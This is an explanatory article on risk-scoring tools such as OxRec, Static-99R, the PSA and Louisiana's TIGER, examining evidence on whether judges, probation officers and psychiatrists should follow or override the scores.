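# Risk-scoring software and professional judgement in mental health and criminal justice

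## What risk scores are and where they are used

A risk score is a number, calculated by software or on a paper scoring sheet, that estimates a person's chance of a future event such as a new arrest, a violent act or a suicide attempt. Courts, probation services, parole boards, hospitals and schools use these scores when deciding whom to release, detain, supervise, treat or monitor. In nearly all of these places, the rules leave the decision to a professional, such as a judge, probation officer or psychiatrist, and treat the score as advice. Critics say that in practice the score often determines the decision and pushes professionals towards caution, and that nobody is held accountable when it is wrong.

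Gooding and Maker (2024), in *The Digital Turn in Mental Health and Disability Law*, trace risk scoring to the 1920s, when statisticians in Europe and North America began to develop formal methods for assessing how likely parolees were to reoffend. Many tools in use today are still checklists with points. Specialists call a tool that combines fixed items by a fixed formula an *actuarial instrument*. Newer systems apply machine learning to health records, or to data from phones and watches. Gooding and Maker think these systems raise largely the same problems as the old scoring sheets, but at greater speed and scale, and with workings that are harder for outsiders to inspect.

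### From the answers to a percentage

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, is a convenient example because its developers have published the whole formula. Dutch probation officers fill it in whenever they advise a prosecutor or a court about a suspect or a convicted person. They did so more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security's report on an investigation that ran from January to October 2025.

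The officer enters thirteen items, among them sex, age, length of detention, earlier violent convictions, education, income, a neighbourhood score, and alcohol and drug misuse. Each answer carries a weight. In the calculation for violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total and drug misuse adds 0.4117. The program adds up the weights and uses a formula to convert the sum into a percentage chance that the person will reoffend within one or two years. The developers intended it to work this way, but the inspectorate found programming errors in the Dutch version. The weights come from a regression, a statistical method that measures how closely each item is associated with the outcome, on the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009.

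The percentage describes a group. A figure of 36 per cent means that roughly 36 in 100 people with similar answers can be expected to reoffend, but it does not show which ones.

Researchers judge such figures in two ways. Calibration is the match between prediction and outcome: of a hundred people with a predicted chance of 20 per cent, about twenty should reoffend. The area under the curve, or AUC, measures ranking. It runs from 0.5, no better than a coin toss, to 1, where everyone who reoffends has a higher score than everyone who does not. OxRec reached 0.75 on the Swedish prisoners and 0.68 on a Dutch sample, which the inspectorate classes as "limited". A tool can rank people tolerably well and still overestimate everyone's chance of reoffending, as OxRec at first did in the Netherlands. Its developers corrected this by multiplying all the predictions by a constant, which left the ranking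 unchanged.

### Cut-offs, and the errors they accept

OxRec then converts its percentage into a category using *cut-offs*, the scores at which a person moves from one risk category to the next. For general reoffending, "low" ends at 30 per cent and "high" begins at 50 per cent. For violent reoffending, the cut-offs are 10 and 30 per cent.

The inspectorate gives a fictional example of the result an officer sees. The person has a 25 per cent chance of general reoffending within one year and a 36 per cent chance within two, and the tool rates the case "medium" based on the two-year figure. If the designers had used the one-year figure, the same answers would have produced a "low" rating, and more data would not help anyone choose between the two figures.

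The cut-off determines the mix of errors. A *false positive* is a person whom the tool flags as high risk but who does not go on to commit the predicted act. A *false negative* is a person whom the tool does not flag but who does commit it. Lowering the cut-off misses fewer dangerous people but flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Moving the cut-off cannot reduce both errors unless the tool itself changes. Whoever sets it is therefore deciding, knowingly or not, how many unnecessary restrictions to accept for each offence prevented.

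Two other quantities matter to that decision. The *base rate* is the share of a population in which the predicted event happens. The *positive predictive value* is the share of people flagged as high risk to whom the event does happen. For a tool of a given quality, the positive predictive value falls as the base rate falls, which makes rare events such as suicide especially hard to predict.

The Dutch probation service uses tools with different cut-offs for "high" risk. For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, its officers use both OxRec and Static-99R, a ten-item checklist that covers age, earlier convictions, whether any victim was a stranger, and similar facts. Six points or more on Static-99R means "high". The inspectorate compared the two tools' categories and read this as starting at a 19.6 per cent chance of sexual reoffending. On OxRec, "high" starts at 30 per cent for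 violent reoffending and 50 per cent for reoffending in general. A 25 per cent chance is therefore high on Static-99R, medium on OxRec's violence scale and low on its general scale.

The comparison shows that "high" stands for no particular probability, so an officer or judge who meets the word twice in one file may be reading about two quite different chances. The risk of confusion is greater because the Dutch software shows officers the Static-99R points and category without any percentage. The comparison does not show where either tool should set its threshold for "high", or that Static-99R is too strict. The tools predict different events, and a society can reasonably act on a smaller chance of rape than of shoplifting. They also cover different periods. The *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives reoffending rates over five and ten years,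 whereas OxRec looks two years ahead. Since chances accumulate with time, the Static-99R threshold would be lower still over two years, so the real gap is probably wider than the figures suggest. The 19.6 per cent figure is also the upper end of a margin of error, and the workbook's estimate for a score of 6 is 17.6 per cent over five years.

Even within Static-99R, the same score can have different labels. A score of 1 is "low" in the Dutch service and "average risk" in the developers' workbook. A score of 6 corresponds to a reoffending rate of 17.6 per cent over five years and a projected 31.2 per cent over twenty. If the evaluator compares the man with the workbook's "high risk/need" group instead of routine correctional samples, the five-year rate is 25.7 per cent. Helmus and colleagues accept that some authorities will set their own cut-offs, for example by sending the top tenth of scorers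 to intensive treatment, in which case the cut-off depends on the number of treatment places. They also encourage evaluators to write "Level IVb" instead of or alongside "well above average", because the ordinary words evoke biases and emotional reactions.

### Recommendation and decision

A *recommendation* is an action that the system proposes based on the score, such as release, detain or admit. A category doesn't specify an action, so somebody has to write the rule that links categories to recommendations.

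The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American tool for bail decisions, formally separates the score from the recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) is a project that publishes guidance on the tool. Its *How the PSA Works* explains that nine factors, all about age, the current charge and the criminal record, produce one score from 1 to 6 for missing a court date, another for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. APPR's *Promoting Success* stresses that the PSA makes no recommendation about release or detention. The recommendation comes from a "release conditions matrix", a table that each locality writes to match scores to conditions of release. APPR's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* says the table should fit local statutes, policies and available resources. Two counties can therefore give identical defendants the same score and different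 advice. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) adds that the matrix should never include detention or money bail, and that reports should express scores as a likelihood of success. The separation may be hard to see in daily work, because one program, the *PSA Scoring App*, computes the scores, applies the local matrix and prepares the report.

Kentucky's legislators had a lot of freedom in deciding which risk scores should lead to a recommendation for release. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the state's own bail checklist, which added up points and classed 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Until June 2011, court officers could tell the judge the risk level over the phone, without a recommendation. Then the legislature, faced with a growing number of prisoners, recommended release without money bail for everyone at low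 or moderate risk. The scores were still calculated the same way. About 90 per cent of cases fell below the cut-off of 14, although judges had previously granted such release in only 32 per cent. A cut-off that matched their existing practice would have been 4. Albright calls the choice of 14 a "normative decision", and points out that the same predictions could have been used with a cut-off of 2, which would have signalled that the state wanted judges to be harsher.

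The last step is the human decision, which in American bail courts always lies with the judge, according to APPR. An *override* is a professional's decision or final rating that departs from the score's category or recommendation. In Kentucky, a judge could override the score by saying a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk". A Dutch probation officer may also depart from OxRec, but has to give reasons.

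Albright arranges these systems along a range of four steps, according to how much they rely on the algorithm:

1. The human decides without any information from an algorithm.
2. The human sees a prediction and no recommendation, as in Kentucky before June 2011.
3. The human sees a prediction and a recommendation, as in Kentucky afterwards.
4. A rule built on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

The difference between the two middle steps matters, since Albright found that adding the recommendation changed judges' decisions by itself. OxRec is hard to place because it proposes no action, but an officer who disagrees with its category has to argue against it, which gives the category some of the force of advice. Officially, almost every tool in this field falls somewhere in the middle, but much of the dispute is over whether such tools work in practice as if they were at step 4.

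### Who uses the scores, and for what

Bail is the most studied use. Judges decide within minutes whether to release a person before trial and on what terms, and the score estimates the chance that the person will be arrested again or miss a hearing. Albright cites a 2020 survey that found that every American state used algorithms somewhere in its criminal justice system.

At sentencing, the court usually sees the score in a report. Dutch probation officers use OxRec when advising on conditions such as treatment or a ban on entering certain places, and the inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention OxRec results. Parole boards, the earliest users of risk scores, weigh them when considering early release.

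The stakes are higher for sex offenders, whom some American states can confine in an institution after they have served their sentences if evaluators judge them likely enough to offend again. Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?* mentions these evaluations and parole as decisions that may depend on whether a person meets a specific risk threshold. Helmus and colleagues suggest scoring two scales for decisions this serious, because each adds some information that the other lacks.

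Formulas are less widely used in forensic psychiatry, the branch that works for courts and secure hospitals. *Ethics Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Violence Risk Assessment* (2020) reports that assessing violence remains largely a matter of expert opinion, because the existing tools predict modestly at best and none has won general acceptance. Many clinicians use *structured professional judgement*, in which they rate a list of known risk factors and then decide the final rating themselves, without a formula. Software is nonetheless starting to be used on the wards. The article describes a Dutch study in which machine learning on clinical notes generally performed as well as the existing tools, or better, at predicting violence among psychiatric inpatients.

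Suicide-risk flags work in a similar way. A program searches a patient's health record for diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier attempts, and alerts a clinician when the combination suggests danger. Technology companies also screen for suicide risk outside medicine. According to the same article, Facebook's suicide-prevention tool had led to at least 3,500 notifications to emergency services by December 2018, and the company had published no data on how those cases turned out.

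School monitoring software scans what pupils write and search for on school accounts or devices, and alerts staff to signs of self-harm or violence. In 2018 Florida's legislature went further by authorising the state to collect certain student mental health data and share it through a state-wide police database. Gooding and Maker cite reports that officials meant to combine this data with social media monitoring to prevent shootings.

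### A diagnosis and a risk classification

These uses mix diagnosis, which identifies a condition a person has, such as schizophrenia or depression, with risk classification, which estimates what the person may do. A second psychiatrist can examine the patient and dispute the diagnosis, but nobody can yet observe whether the patient will be violent next year. If a hospital detains the patient and no violence follows, that doesn't show whether the prediction was right, because the detention may have prevented it.

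The use of force increasingly depends on a person's risk classification. Most people with a psychiatric diagnosis harm nobody, and many legal systems allow them to be confined only if they are also a danger to themselves or others. An emergency room can confine one patient and release another with the same illness because their clinicians estimated the danger differently. Bail and sentencing decisions often involve no diagnosis. Gooding and Maker describe a similar change within psychiatry. According to the sociologist Robert Castel, managing risk had become a core duty of everyone in the profession by 1990. Mental health services in many countries now concentrate on intervening before harm occurs.

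*Ethics Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Violence Risk Assessment* illustrates the point with an invented patient. Kyle is nineteen, takes an antidepressant and has no criminal record. He has a history of depression but has never been detained for it. After seeing a horror film, he searches the web obsessively for material on cannibalism, and his smart watch records a raised pulse. A hypothetical algorithm flags him as about to become violent, and he is detained in a psychiatric hospital for thirty days, although he denies any violent intention.

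Gooding and Maker recount that police in Canada compiled information about people who had harmed themselves or attempted suicide. The information reached the United States border authorities, who used it, without any risk score, to refuse several Canadians entry. These people did not have to be ill or to have committed a crime for the record to count against them. *Diagnostic authority*, the power to say that a person is ill, dangerous or at risk and thereby affect what others do, evidently reaches well beyond the clinic.

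There are four main views on who should hold that power when software supplies the estimate. Some hold that formulas predict better than people do, so professionals should follow the statistics in most cases. Others see an *authority shift*, in which diagnostic authority has moved in practice from the professional to the software, even where the law forbids it. Defenders of the professional want a person who knows the case to stay in charge and treat the score as one piece of evidence. The most sceptical hold that predictions of this kind are too weak to justify coercing an individual, whether a person or a program makes them.

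## The case for letting the statistics decide

People who would let the statistics decide argue first that this would reduce errors. If a formula predicts violence or a missed court date better than the psychiatrist or judge does, letting the professional overrule it will, on balance, lock up more harmless people, release more dangerous ones, or both. Discretion also lets prejudice and mood affect decisions, whereas a formula gives the same result for the same facts whoever is on duty. On this view, shifting authority to the formula benefits patients, defendants and the people they might have hurt.

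The claim covers prediction only. Somebody still has to choose the cut-off, as Kentucky's legislators did.

### Two ways to combine the same facts

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, set out the argument in the form it still takes in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished the kind of information people use from the way they combine it. Once recorded as a rating, a psychiatrist's impression from an interview can go into a formula as easily as a test score can. Meehl asked which predicts better once the facts have been collected, a person thinking them over or a fixed rule that adds them up.

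Many practitioners answer that they use both statistical prediction and their own judgement. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reply that the two methods disagree in a sizeable share of cases, and that a board which must either grant or refuse parole must then follow one of them.

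Meehl found about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's. He judged that the clinicians did better in one, but a later check of its statistics found a tie. In all the others, the formula did as well or better. The earliest study dates from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 background factors were favourable for each of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the tally at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1941 study, Wittman scored patients with schizophrenia on 30 items before they had electroshock therapy. Among the patients who did not improve, the scale's predictions were right for about 85 per cent and the hospital psychiatrists' for about 49 per cent. Many of the 30 items were clinical impressions,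 so the scale's success depended partly on clinicians' judgement.

Grove, Zald and colleagues updated the count in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the clinicians. Grove and Meehl, who published the main results in advance, counted a difference as decisive only if it was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that standard, the formulas did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8 (about 6 per cent), and the two were roughly level in 64. The eight studies share no obvious feature that would identify a type of case to leave to clinicians. Clinicians' experience made little or no difference, and in most of the studies they had more information than the formula did.

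Formulas seldom did worse than professionals in these studies, but the figures don't show that they usually did better. The two did about equally well in nearly half the studies, and on the strictest analysis from 2000 the formula was substantially better in only 33 per cent. Grove and Meehl prefer the formula when results are equal because it costs less. Meehl once estimated that reaching decisions in a case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The saving is a fair reason for a clinic to change its routine, but it matters less when somebody's liberty is at stake.

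Grove and Meehl trace part of the clinicians' deficit to inconsistency, because people give the same fact more weight in one case than in the next. Recent court data support this. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, examined more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In matched similar cases, magistrates agreed with their own earlier rulings 76 per cent of the time and with each other only about 55 per cent of the time. The study did not cover what defendants did afterwards, so it doesn't show which magistrates were right, but it does show that the ruling depends heavily on who hears the case. Manchanda and colleagues do not want to replace the magistrates, because somebody has to catch wrong data and unusual circumstances.

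Another argument for formulas is their openness. According to a 2014 comment included in *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, an annotated reading list, formulas are more explicit and public than judges' reasoning, and therefore easier to control democratically and to improve, even if they are no fairer or more accurate. The argument applies to OxRec, but not to a formula that its owner keeps secret.

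### The broken leg

Grove and Meehl argue that group percentages matter in individual cases, against the common complaint that the person in front of the judge is unique. They imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two six-chamber revolvers, one holding a single round and the other five. He would still care which one he picked up. They concede that it can be hard to decide which group to use, because one person belongs to several, and each can give a different figure that is correct for that group. When Meehl was 75, his chance of dying within the year rose when an actuary took account of his damaged heart valve and fell again when his daily five-mile walk was included.

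Some facts are so rare that no formula includes them, and Meehl himself gave the best-known example. A formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then the researcher learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stand by the 84 per cent. Each such fact is unusual, but there are many kinds, and together they may affect a fair number of cases.

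Professionals often cite the broken leg to justify overriding formulas in general. Grove and Meehl think it justifies very few overrides. They reason that where the clinician and the formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. Suppose they make 100 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 20. In each of the 20, exactly one of them is right. If the clinician is right in 12 and the formula in 8, the clinician makes four more correct predictions overall. More generally, if the clinician overrides the formula in a share *q* of cases and is right in a share *h* of those, the clinician's accuracy exceeds the formula's by *q*(2*h* − 1), which is positive only if *h* is more than one half. Since studies nearly always find that clinicians are no more accurate than formulas, their overrides must usually be wrong at least as often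 as they are right. Grove and Meehl say clinicians miss this because they remember the errors that overriding would have prevented and forget the ones it would have added.

A hip cast is also much better evidence than most grounds for an override. Anyone can check that the cast is there, and everyone knows what it stops a person from doing. A parole board member who senses remorse cannot be sure that the remorse is real or that it makes a new offence less likely.

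Grove and Meehl point out a gap in the reasoning. Clinicians also depart from the formula when they have no special fact in mind, because they weigh the ordinary facts differently or erratically. These departures may do enough damage to hide the benefit of a smaller number of good overrides, which a ban on all overrides would lose. They therefore advise clinicians to set a high threshold for departing from a formula. In 1996 they knew of no study that had examined the question.

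### New York, and the defendants nobody could observe

Researchers later turned to bail courts, where they could examine many more decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used records from New York City to ask whether a machine-learning model would have made better decisions than the judges about whom to release before trial. Their model combined many decision trees, each of which sorts defendants through a series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and earlier arrests.

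A jailed defendant has no chance to miss a hearing or commit a new offence in the city, so if the model would release somebody whom the judge detained, nobody knows how that person would have behaved. It is risky to assume that he would have acted like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have seen a good reason to detain him that is not in the data.

Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so outcomes for the people lenient judges release provide evidence about the people strict judges detain. Where this left uncertainty, they calculated upper and lower limits. As Manchanda and colleagues summarise the result, the model predicted missed court dates better than judges did and reduced both detention and racial disparities.

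Those gains are estimates of what would have happened if the model had made the decisions. The study is also dated, because it compared a model with judges working without one. Many American judges now see a score, so the practical question is whether overriding it leads to better decisions.

### What happens when judges overrule the tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) tested this in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The detailed figures below come from a December 2022 draft of the paper, and the published abstract repeats the main percentages. The data cover 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based tool gave each defendant one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended detention in about 16 per cent of cases. Judges could overrule the tool,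 and they detained 12 per cent of the defendants it would have released and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained.

A judge may override a tool because she sees the person's risk differently, or because she is stricter or more lenient in general. Angelova and colleagues separate these reasons by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, they work out what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. They then compare the misconduct rates, meaning the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. A judge who ranks people exactly as the tool does will have the same misconduct rate as the tool, however strict she is. A higher rate means that her ranking was worse than the tool's.

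The New York problem also arises here, because the tool's 80 per cent includes people whom the judge detained. Angelova and colleagues take all the defendants below a given score and plot the share each judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. They draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone in the group. The misconduct rate at that point is their estimate for the whole group, including the people no one released.

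On these estimates, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 per cent did better. At the same release rate, misconduct among the people released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher under the average judge than under the tool. About 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The draft concludes that the city could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everybody, which is true of the rate per released person, but the total would have risen. Among the people the judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were rearrested, while the estimate for all defendants is 14.7 per cent. Because the judges released 83 per cent of defendants, their rate works out at about 13 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants, against nearly 15 if everyone goes free. It is safer to compare the judges and the tool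 at the same number of releases. On that basis, Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the tool would prevent about 300 offences a year.

### What the better judges seem to know

Angelova and colleagues divide the judges into those who very probably do worse than the tool and the rest. The two groups override the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who look similar on paper. They also use the recorded facts in almost the same way. For example, both groups are about 14 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who is already on probation or parole than one with the same score who is not.

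The difference must therefore lie in what the file leaves out. Angelova and colleagues built a model for each group of judges that predicted the group's release decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Presumably the better judges pick up something useful at the hearing, such as a defence lawyer's account of the defendant's ties to the community. This is an inference by elimination, because nobody recorded what the judges noticed or why they acted on it.

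More direct evidence of what misleads the weaker judges comes from cases in which a person was arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The judge hearing such a case is usually not the one who released the person, and the case has almost no bearing on the defendants who come next. Yet over the four shifts after hearing one, the weaker judges cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges barely changed theirs. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants, so discretion let in prejudice as well as error.

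The study supplies some of the evidence that Grove and Meehl lacked in 1996. A minority of judges make enough good overrides to beat the formula, but the freedom to override makes most judges less accurate. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule on overrides suits everyone. Most judges might do better to follow the formula strictly, while the most skilled improve on it by departing from it.

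A court that wanted to act on this would have to keep records of its judges' performance, because their backgrounds are a poor guide to skill. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict it. The only clear pattern was that former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Past performance was more informative, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But the estimate is imprecise and covers only 62 judges, so it would be weak grounds for taking discretion away from any one of them.

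### How the result stands up to objections

All of these results measure new crime by arrest, so someone who offends undetected counts as a success and someone arrested by mistake counts as a failure. If officers patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a tool trained on arrests will rate the residents as riskier, and a judge who corrects for this may look like a poor forecaster. Supporters can reply that the city's law defines misconduct as a missed court date or a new arrest, so the study tests judges on the task the law sets them. The judges who did badly overall also tended to do badly on missed court dates alone, which depend less on policing. But most of the recorded misconduct consisted of arrests, so the reply is only partly convincing. The study gives good grounds for thinking that judges predict arrests worse than the tool does, but weaker grounds for thinking that they predict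 crime worse.

Judges may also have aims other than prediction. For example, a judge might accept more missed hearings to treat racial groups more equally, which would look like an error in a comparison of misconduct rates. This objection is easier to answer for bail, because the law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also looked for other aims in the data. The judges who predicted badly tended to produce larger gaps between white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct, so a concern for equality does not explain their results. However, the tool also produced substantial gaps, and about a third of the judges had smaller ones. All these comparisons also depend on arrests, so the doubts about arrests apply here too.

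It is harder to dismiss the possibility that some judges are mainly trying to prevent violence. Only about 2 per cent of cases involved a new violent arrest, and a judge's overall performance was a much weaker guide to how well she did on those cases. A judge who worries mainly about violent crime and hardly at all about missed hearings could look worse in this study than she is by her own standards. Angelova and colleagues accept that their kind of comparison is much harder to make at sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several goals at once.

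The claim that most judges do worse than chance depends heavily on how money bail is treated. The tool never recommends money bail, but judges set it in 47 per cent of cases, and a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail whatever the judge intended. When Angelova and colleagues counted only releases that did not depend on payment, the share of judges doing worse than chance fell from 69 to 8 per cent, so much of the original figure may reflect bad guesses about what people could afford. The comparison with the tool is sturdier, since nearly all the judges still did worse than the tool under this measure.

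This result depends on estimating how detained people would have behaved. Without the straight-line method, the share of judges who do worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, because the detained defendants might all have behaved well or all badly. The method is credible because some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line does not have to extend far beyond real cases. Several other ways of drawing the line put the share between 87 and 98 per cent. The result is therefore unlikely to come from one statistical choice, though all these checks assume that courts assign cases almost at random.

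### How far the evidence reaches beyond bail

The modern studies of New York, Harris County and the mid-Atlantic city are all about bail. The evidence from psychiatry is older and comes mostly from the studies that Meehl and Grove reviewed, which cover mental health diagnosis, treatment outcomes and violence alongside unrelated subjects such as business failure. Those studies make it reasonable to expect formulas to match or beat psychiatrists at many forecasts, but they don't show what happens when a psychiatrist on a ward today sees a score and overrides it. For suicide, there is a more basic dispute over whether any method predicts well enough to act on.

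Grove and Meehl would reject the view that a hospital must wait for its own study before using a formula. A formula may lose some accuracy among new patients, they argue, but clinicians also learned their habits elsewhere, and nobody has tested those habits. OxRec partly supports their argument, since it still ranked people better than chance when it moved from Sweden to the Netherlands. But its early Dutch estimates were too high, and with fixed cut-offs, such overestimates put too many people in the "high" category even when the ranking is sound.

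Their remedy is to have a clerk or trainee tally the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases. This works for forecasts of recovery after treatment, but less well for dangerousness, because detention prevents anyone from seeing what the person would have done if free. Angelova and colleagues could work around this problem in bail decisions because cases reached judges almost at random and the law gave the judges one measurable aim. A psychiatrist deciding whether to admit someone usually has to consider the need for treatment as well as the danger, so even if a hospital assigned patients to psychiatrists at random, it would be harder to tell which overrides were mistakes.

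## The case that software takes over the judgement

Whether overrides do more good than harm matters only if professionals still make up their own minds about a case. Critics who think authority is shifting to the software doubt that they do, even where the score is officially only advisory. *Human control of technology*, a discussion of algorithms in mental health care, warns that such systems may become a "substitute decision-maker" for both staff and patients. A clinician may follow the system's suggestion despite disagreeing with it, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result. The warning comes without figures on how often clinicians do this.

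Authority can shift to the software by law or in practice. A legislature can make the score decisive, so that the professional cannot depart from it. Or the professional can legally depart from the score but rarely does, or does so only after it has already influenced her view. Anyone can confirm a shift by law by reading the statute, but a shift in practice is much harder to prove, because an officer who agrees with the score after careful thought leaves the same record as one who copied it.

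### Parole in Louisiana

Louisiana made the shift by law. Its corrections department uses a risk score called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). The department developed it about a decade ago with researchers at Louisiana State University and a federal grant of $1.75 million. In 2025 the American news organisation ProPublica and the local outlet Verite News reported how the tool's purpose had changed. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told them that the aim was to find the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them counselling, therapy and job training. In 2018 officials also began using the scores in parole decisions, where a low score could help a prisoner. The university reported in 2021 that Theortric Givens had left Angola prison after 44 years partly because of his low score.

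Under a law that Governor Jeff Landry signed in March 2024, only prisoners whom TIGER rates as low risk can now ask for parole. The rule applies to people who were already in prison, because the legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August 2024.

According to ProPublica, the factors in TIGER include a person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Most of these are facts about the past, and none of the factors reflects what the person has done in prison to change. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, although some would not qualify for parole anyway. Between August and mid-December 2024, the state cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the prisoner's score.

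One of these hearings was Calvin Alexander's. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him that his moderate score made him ineligible.

Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar criminal history, but his hearing took place in 2021, when the board could still release someone with that score. His prison warden described how hard Allen had worked on his addictions, and said he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong about him, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, was working full time as a truck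 driver and had kept to the terms of his parole. Many people with a moderate rating never reoffend, so his success doesn't show that the score was wrong. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board until 2024, said that he gave more weight to a prisoner's conduct and completed programmes than to a moderate score, and also considered whether the warden or the victims supported release. The board can no longer weigh any of this for prisoners rated above low risk.

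The software also can't allow for rare facts like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example. Alexander's blindness and wheelchair are as easy to check as a hip cast. But they are weaker evidence, since a person can sell or use drugs without good eyesight, and a board might well have turned him down. The 2024 law removed the occasion for anyone to consider the question.

Louisiana has reached the last of Albright's four steps, where a rule built on the algorithm determines the outcome, but only for refusals. The score can keep someone in prison without any human assessment, but a prisoner with a low score still needs a hearing and a unanimous vote of the board to be released.

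The parole board lost this power to the legislators and to whoever sets the cut-off between low and moderate risk, none of whom meets the prisoner, so it is a little misleading to say that the software took it. The legislature decided to exclude people at moderate risk as well as those at high risk. If it had excluded only those at high risk, Alexander would have kept his hearing with the same score. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia, objects that counting past employment makes poorer people less eligible for parole. A board member who shared her concern could once have discounted that part of the score.

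Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, argued that it would make the system more efficient, because unrealistic petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. The board's annual reports give this little support, since the number of cases it heard fell by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023. The number of people paroled each month then fell from 32 in 2023 to six after the law took effect. TIGER can't explain all of that fall, because the legislature began requiring a unanimous vote at the same time, and Landry appointed five new members to the seven-member board. ProPublica noted in a later article that prisoners must also keep a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one.

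Seven criminal justice experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to exclude large groups of prisoners from parole automatically. Louisiana is therefore a clear example of a law shifting judgement to software, but poor evidence of how common such shifts are. The reporters also learned that some board members had refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score even before the law required it, when the score was officially only advice.

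### What a Dutch probation officer sees, and when

The Dutch probation service, by contrast, tells its officers in manuals and training that OxRec supplements their judgement and does not replace it. But the inspectorate's report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, describes a procedure that could, at several points, push officers towards the score.

An officer preparing advice begins with a structured questionnaire, the RISC, which covers nine areas, including housing, finances, social network, addiction and attitude. She collects the official records and talks to the suspect and to people around him. She then completes OxRec, which is compulsory in every case. The software automatically copies its percentage and category into her report, so she can't leave out a result she distrusts. It prompts her for her own final rating straight after showing her the result.

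In 2021, a Dutch advisory council on criminal justice wrote that an officer whose view differs from the OxRec score may revise her view or keep it and give reasons. Under this wording, she has to explain departing from the score but not changing her view to match it.

The probation academy's training podcast added to the pressure. Its speakers advised officers to use both OxRec and their own judgement, but told them the latter was as reliable as a coin toss. The inspectorate cites no study in which Dutch officers did that badly. Even the review by Grove and colleagues, which favours formulas, doesn't support such a low opinion of professionals.

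The speakers also discussed an officer who thinks the risk is medium when OxRec rates it low. They suggested checking whether the percentage was only a point or two below the medium category, and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly. The inspectorate reads this as encouragement to adopt the tool's result, but an officer could also take a score just below medium as support for her own rating. Either way, she settles the disagreement by looking again at the score rather than going back to what she knows about the person.

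### What 78 per cent agreement can show

In 2023 and 2024, officers' final ratings matched OxRec's category in 78 per cent of cases. For the tools used with sex offenders, the figure was 82.1 per cent. Critics can cite this agreement as a sign that officers usually defer to the score, but the inspectorate warns that the figures don't show what officers would have decided without it.

The match could be high even if officers were not deferring to the software. The questionnaire and OxRec cover much of the same ground, including criminal history, work, income and addiction, so a careful officer who never saw the score would often choose the same category. With only three categories, some agreement would also arise by chance. And a mismatch in 22 per cent of cases means that officers departed from the tool more than 9,500 times a year, which suggests that they have not simply given up their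 judgement. But some of the officers who agreed may have started with a different view and changed it when they saw the result, and the figures cannot be used to distinguish them from officers who reached the same category independently.

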